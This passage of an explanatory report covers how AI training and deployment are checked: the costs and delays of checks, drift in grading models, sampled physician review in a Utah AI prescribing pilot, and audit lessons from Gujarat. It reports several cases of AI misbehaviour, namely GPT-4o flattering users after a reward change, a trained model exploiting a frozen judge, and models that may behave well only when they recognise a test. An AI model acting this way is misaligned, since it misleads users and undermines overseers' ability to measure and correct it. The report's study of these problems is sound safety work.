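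Repeated reports help when the verifier misses a fault by chance. If each report has a 30 percent chance of catching the fault, sixteen independent reports will all miss it only 0.3 percent of the time. But if the verifier never recognises a certain kind of fault, more reports won't help. The prover's training started from the verifier's parameters in each round, so the two may well have shared such blind spots.

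Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate. The final results are better evidence. Experts graded the model's best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions and found 20 complete. All 20 had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. On the unsolved problems, the model typically found the real faults in its work. These results make a large gap between the model's grades and the experts' unlikely on such problems, but the sample is small. Even if every proof that passes all 64 checks in a test of this size is complete, up to 14 percent of similar passing proofs could still be wrong.

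Nobody has published a second full-size run with human labels in the last two rounds, which would show how much the experts' labels mattered. Similar comparisons are missing for Moonshot's updated critic and DeepSeek's V4 judge. Training a large model twice, once with a safeguard and once without, is expensive and produces one model the company doesn't want. Companies also choose what to disclose, and they are more likely to report a method that worked than a run that collapsed. Their reports are therefore good evidence of what is possible but weak evidence of how few checks would have been enough.

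### A warning that did not stop a release

OpenAI gave an unusually open account of a failure in spring 2025. On April 25 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, standard tests gave good results and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test that measured flattery but released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

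The favorable results were less independent than they looked. A thumbs-up in training and a user's preference in a trial both measure whether people like an answer, and people often like flattery, so the trial was likely to have the same bias as the new reward. The expert testers came closer to a ground-truth check because they judged the behavior itself. But their concern was vague and unquantified, and OpenAI's managers couldn't tell whether it came from a bad model or an overcautious tester.

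A rule about what happens after a bad result might have prevented this release, but more checks of the same kind would not have. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good.

### Price, delay and danger

The price of a check varies enormously. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured $0.0002 per grade from a small language-model judge and $0.0016 from a strong one. Lambert estimated that a human comparison cost at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten. In the table below, the figure for grading a proof is an illustration that assumes half an hour of work at $100 an hour. The other entries without exact figures are rough orders of magnitude.

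| Check | Price | Delay | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (not ground truth) | $0.0002 to $0.0016 | Seconds | None |
| Unit test | Usually well under a cent | Milliseconds to minutes | Little, if the code is isolated |
| Proof checker | Computing time, plus translating the theorem | Seconds to minutes | None |
| Person comparing two answers | $1 to more than $10 | Minutes to days | Little |
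| Expert grading a proof | About $50 | Hours to weeks | None |
| Clinical trial | Often millions of dollars in total | Years | Injury to patients |

At these prices, checks account for most of the cost even when they are rare. Grading a million answers with the strong judge costs about $1,600, while checking 1 percent of them at $10 each costs $100,000. A manager who wants to save money will therefore look at the check rate first, since cutting it to 0.1 percent saves $90,000. But an audit doesn't need to check a fixed percentage of a very large run. The 400 checks in the earlier example would cost $4,000 however many answers the judge graded.

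The cost of a check also depends on whether it can be reused. Once an expert has written the answer to a mathematics problem, a program can compare every later attempt with it. If the model tries the problem sixteen times in each of ten passes, a $10 answer is enough to grade 160 attempts, at about 6 cents each. Most of the cost of unit tests and translated theorems also comes at the start. But an expert has to judge each new essay or written proof separately. This difference explains much of why laboratories report true grades for every answer on some tasks and almost none on others.

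Reusable checks can reach a scale beyond what people could match. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general tasks, coding, and tasks that require long sequences of actions. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. These are isolated environments where a model's code can run without harming anything else. Moonshot's took 49 milliseconds to restore from a saved state. Not every sandbox corresponds to one check, but the same number of human comparisons at $10 each would have cost more than $500 million.

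One set of expert grades can cost more than the training it is used for. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 processors for 198 hours and R1 on the same number for about 80 hours, and used another 5,000 processor hours to prepare examples. At an assumed $2 per processor hour, this cost roughly $295,000, not counting the model DeepSeek started from. At $50 per proof, having an expert grade one proof for each of Shao and colleagues' 17,503 problems would cost about $875,000. A proof-writing model produces many proofs per problem, so having experts grade them all would cost far more.

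Delay can rule out a check that a laboratory could easily afford. The reinforcement learning for R1 lasted about 80 hours. A panel of experts that needed two weeks would have finished after the run was over, and any measurement of whether users were better off a month later would also have come too late. Such results can still improve the judge for the next model, but that model may learn different ways to exploit it. A laboratory could pause training and wait for the results, though its processors would then sit idle or do other work.

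Some checks are too dangerous to run on any budget, such as testing doubtful medical advice on patients. Laboratories can instead use past cases with known outcomes. These are safe and quick, but they only show what happened under the treatment each patient received, which may not be the one the model recommends. Laboratories can also have a doctor approve each recommendation first, which prevents some harm but replaces the medical outcome with an expert's opinion.

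### Checks that are rare by design

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Physician review decreases as the system treats more patients (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews every decision after it is made. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake at any stage.

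The three stages protect patients to different degrees. In the first, the physician can stop a bad prescription, but in the second, the physician can only find it after the patient has received it. A clean record also doesn't rule out errors. If the physician finds none in the first 100 cases, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent, and after 500 clean cases it is probably below 0.6 percent. These figures apply only to the system and the kind of patients that the physician reviewed. If the company updated the model, the old record would no longer be a good guide, and it would be safest to start counting again.

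Weekly samples catch large changes better than small ones. Suppose the physician reviews 20 cases a week. If the error rate jumps to 5 percent, the first week's sample has a 64 percent chance of containing an error. If it rises to only 1 percent, the chance is 18 percent. A small sample is reasonable for acne creams, where a few more weeks of rare errors would probably do little damage, but much harder to justify for a drug whose side effects can kill.

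An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested rare checks on human auditors. Each factory there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors found only 7 percent of factories breaking the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements found 59 percent. The auditors therefore accepted 93 percent of factories when only 41 percent complied, which is a judge–truth gap of 0.52 in this report's terms.

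For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent staff to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. Because the repeated measurements were only one of several changes, the experiment can't show how much they would have achieved alone. They may have worked largely because the auditors no longer depended on the factories for their income.

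An auditor who knows that one reading in ten may be repeated has a reason to be careful with all ten, whereas a model's training update responds only to grades already given. The Gujarat result is therefore more relevant to the people who run the training than to the model. A team that expects outsiders to repeat a random part of its evaluation has a reason to report all of it accurately.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

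When the judge's average grade falls, the model may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. This is a common problem for companies that rent a judge, because the provider can replace it with a new version without notice. Li's method distinguishes the two explanations using items, called anchors, that people have already graded. The current judge regrades one anchor at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so if the judge's grades on them move away from the human grades, the judge must have changed.

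Li tested this on 1,498 assistant answers with human grades for five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. For each quality, the program simulates two gamblers who start with $1 each. One bets that the judge has become more lenient, and the other bets that it has become harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so each gambler has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching $100. The chance that any of the ten gamblers reaches $100 and sets off a false alarm is therefore at most 10 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new grade has no such limit, and in Li's experiment it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

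The results depended heavily on the number of anchors. In one test, Li replaced the judge with a newer model that gave slightly higher grades, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one graded after every five ordinary items, but in only 4 runs with 50 anchors and one graded after every 20. A second test made the judge much harsher. With the smaller set of anchors, the program attributed the lower grades to the product in 48 of 60 runs, although only the judge had changed.

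The human labels for this method are inexpensive. At $10 each, 200 anchors cost $2,000, and a company can use them for months. Including the repeated grading, the system cost about 64 percent as much as having the strong judge grade every item. Detection wasn't fast, though. In the runs with the slightly more lenient judge, the alarm typically came about 500 items after the change.

Anchors can show that the judge has changed, but not that the model has learned to write answers that an unchanged judge overrates. In Zhou's experiment, a frozen judge accepted more wrong answers after training because the answers had changed. Its grades on a fixed set of old answers would have stayed the same. A laboratory whose judge changes during training, as in DeepSeek V4, needs anchors to track the judge and ground-truth checks on new answers to track the gap.

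Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied this second kind of drift after deployment, where the judge stays the same but the cases change. Their judges graded online-shopping conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation. In each run of 500 messages, the mix of good and bad messages changed abruptly after message 214. A program rewrote the judge's instructions at fixed points, using human grades for earlier messages.

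The rewriting helped, but it also fitted the judge to the old cases, so a judge could do very well on recent checks and then fail on something new. In one set of runs, a method that revised the scoring guide had 58 percent less error than the original instructions just before the change. Immediately afterwards it had 12 percent more, and by the end, after two more revisions, it had 25 percent less. All twelve methods tested lost some of their advantage after the change. They were all ahead of the original instructions at the end, though most did not regain their full lead.

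In most of the tests, revising the instructions in response to errors worked better than revising them on a fixed timetable. The same method had an overall error of 0.47 points on a five-point scale when the program revised the instructions as soon as the average error over the last 20 messages passed a threshold, compared with 0.53 under the timetable. However, the program had a human grade for every message immediately. A company with grades for only 1 percent of its messages would need about 2,000 messages to collect 20 grades, so it would react later.

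### When a model can recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being checked. A model that can tell the difference could do well in the checks and behave differently elsewhere. If it gives bad answers to 10 percent of ordinary requests, but recognises half of all tests and behaves well in those, the tests will show an error rate of about 5 percent. Running more tests would reduce the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 10 percent.

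According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Such signs make good test results less reassuring, though they don't prove that a model behaves differently in tests.

A laboratory can make checks harder for a model to recognise by waiting until the model has answered before choosing which answers to check. If it draws a random sample from ordinary training tasks or, with users' permission, their real requests, nothing in the request can reveal that somebody will check the answer. This works for mistakes common enough to turn up in a sample. To find out how a model would behave in a rare and dangerous situation, a laboratory usually has to stage one, which is easier for the model to recognise.
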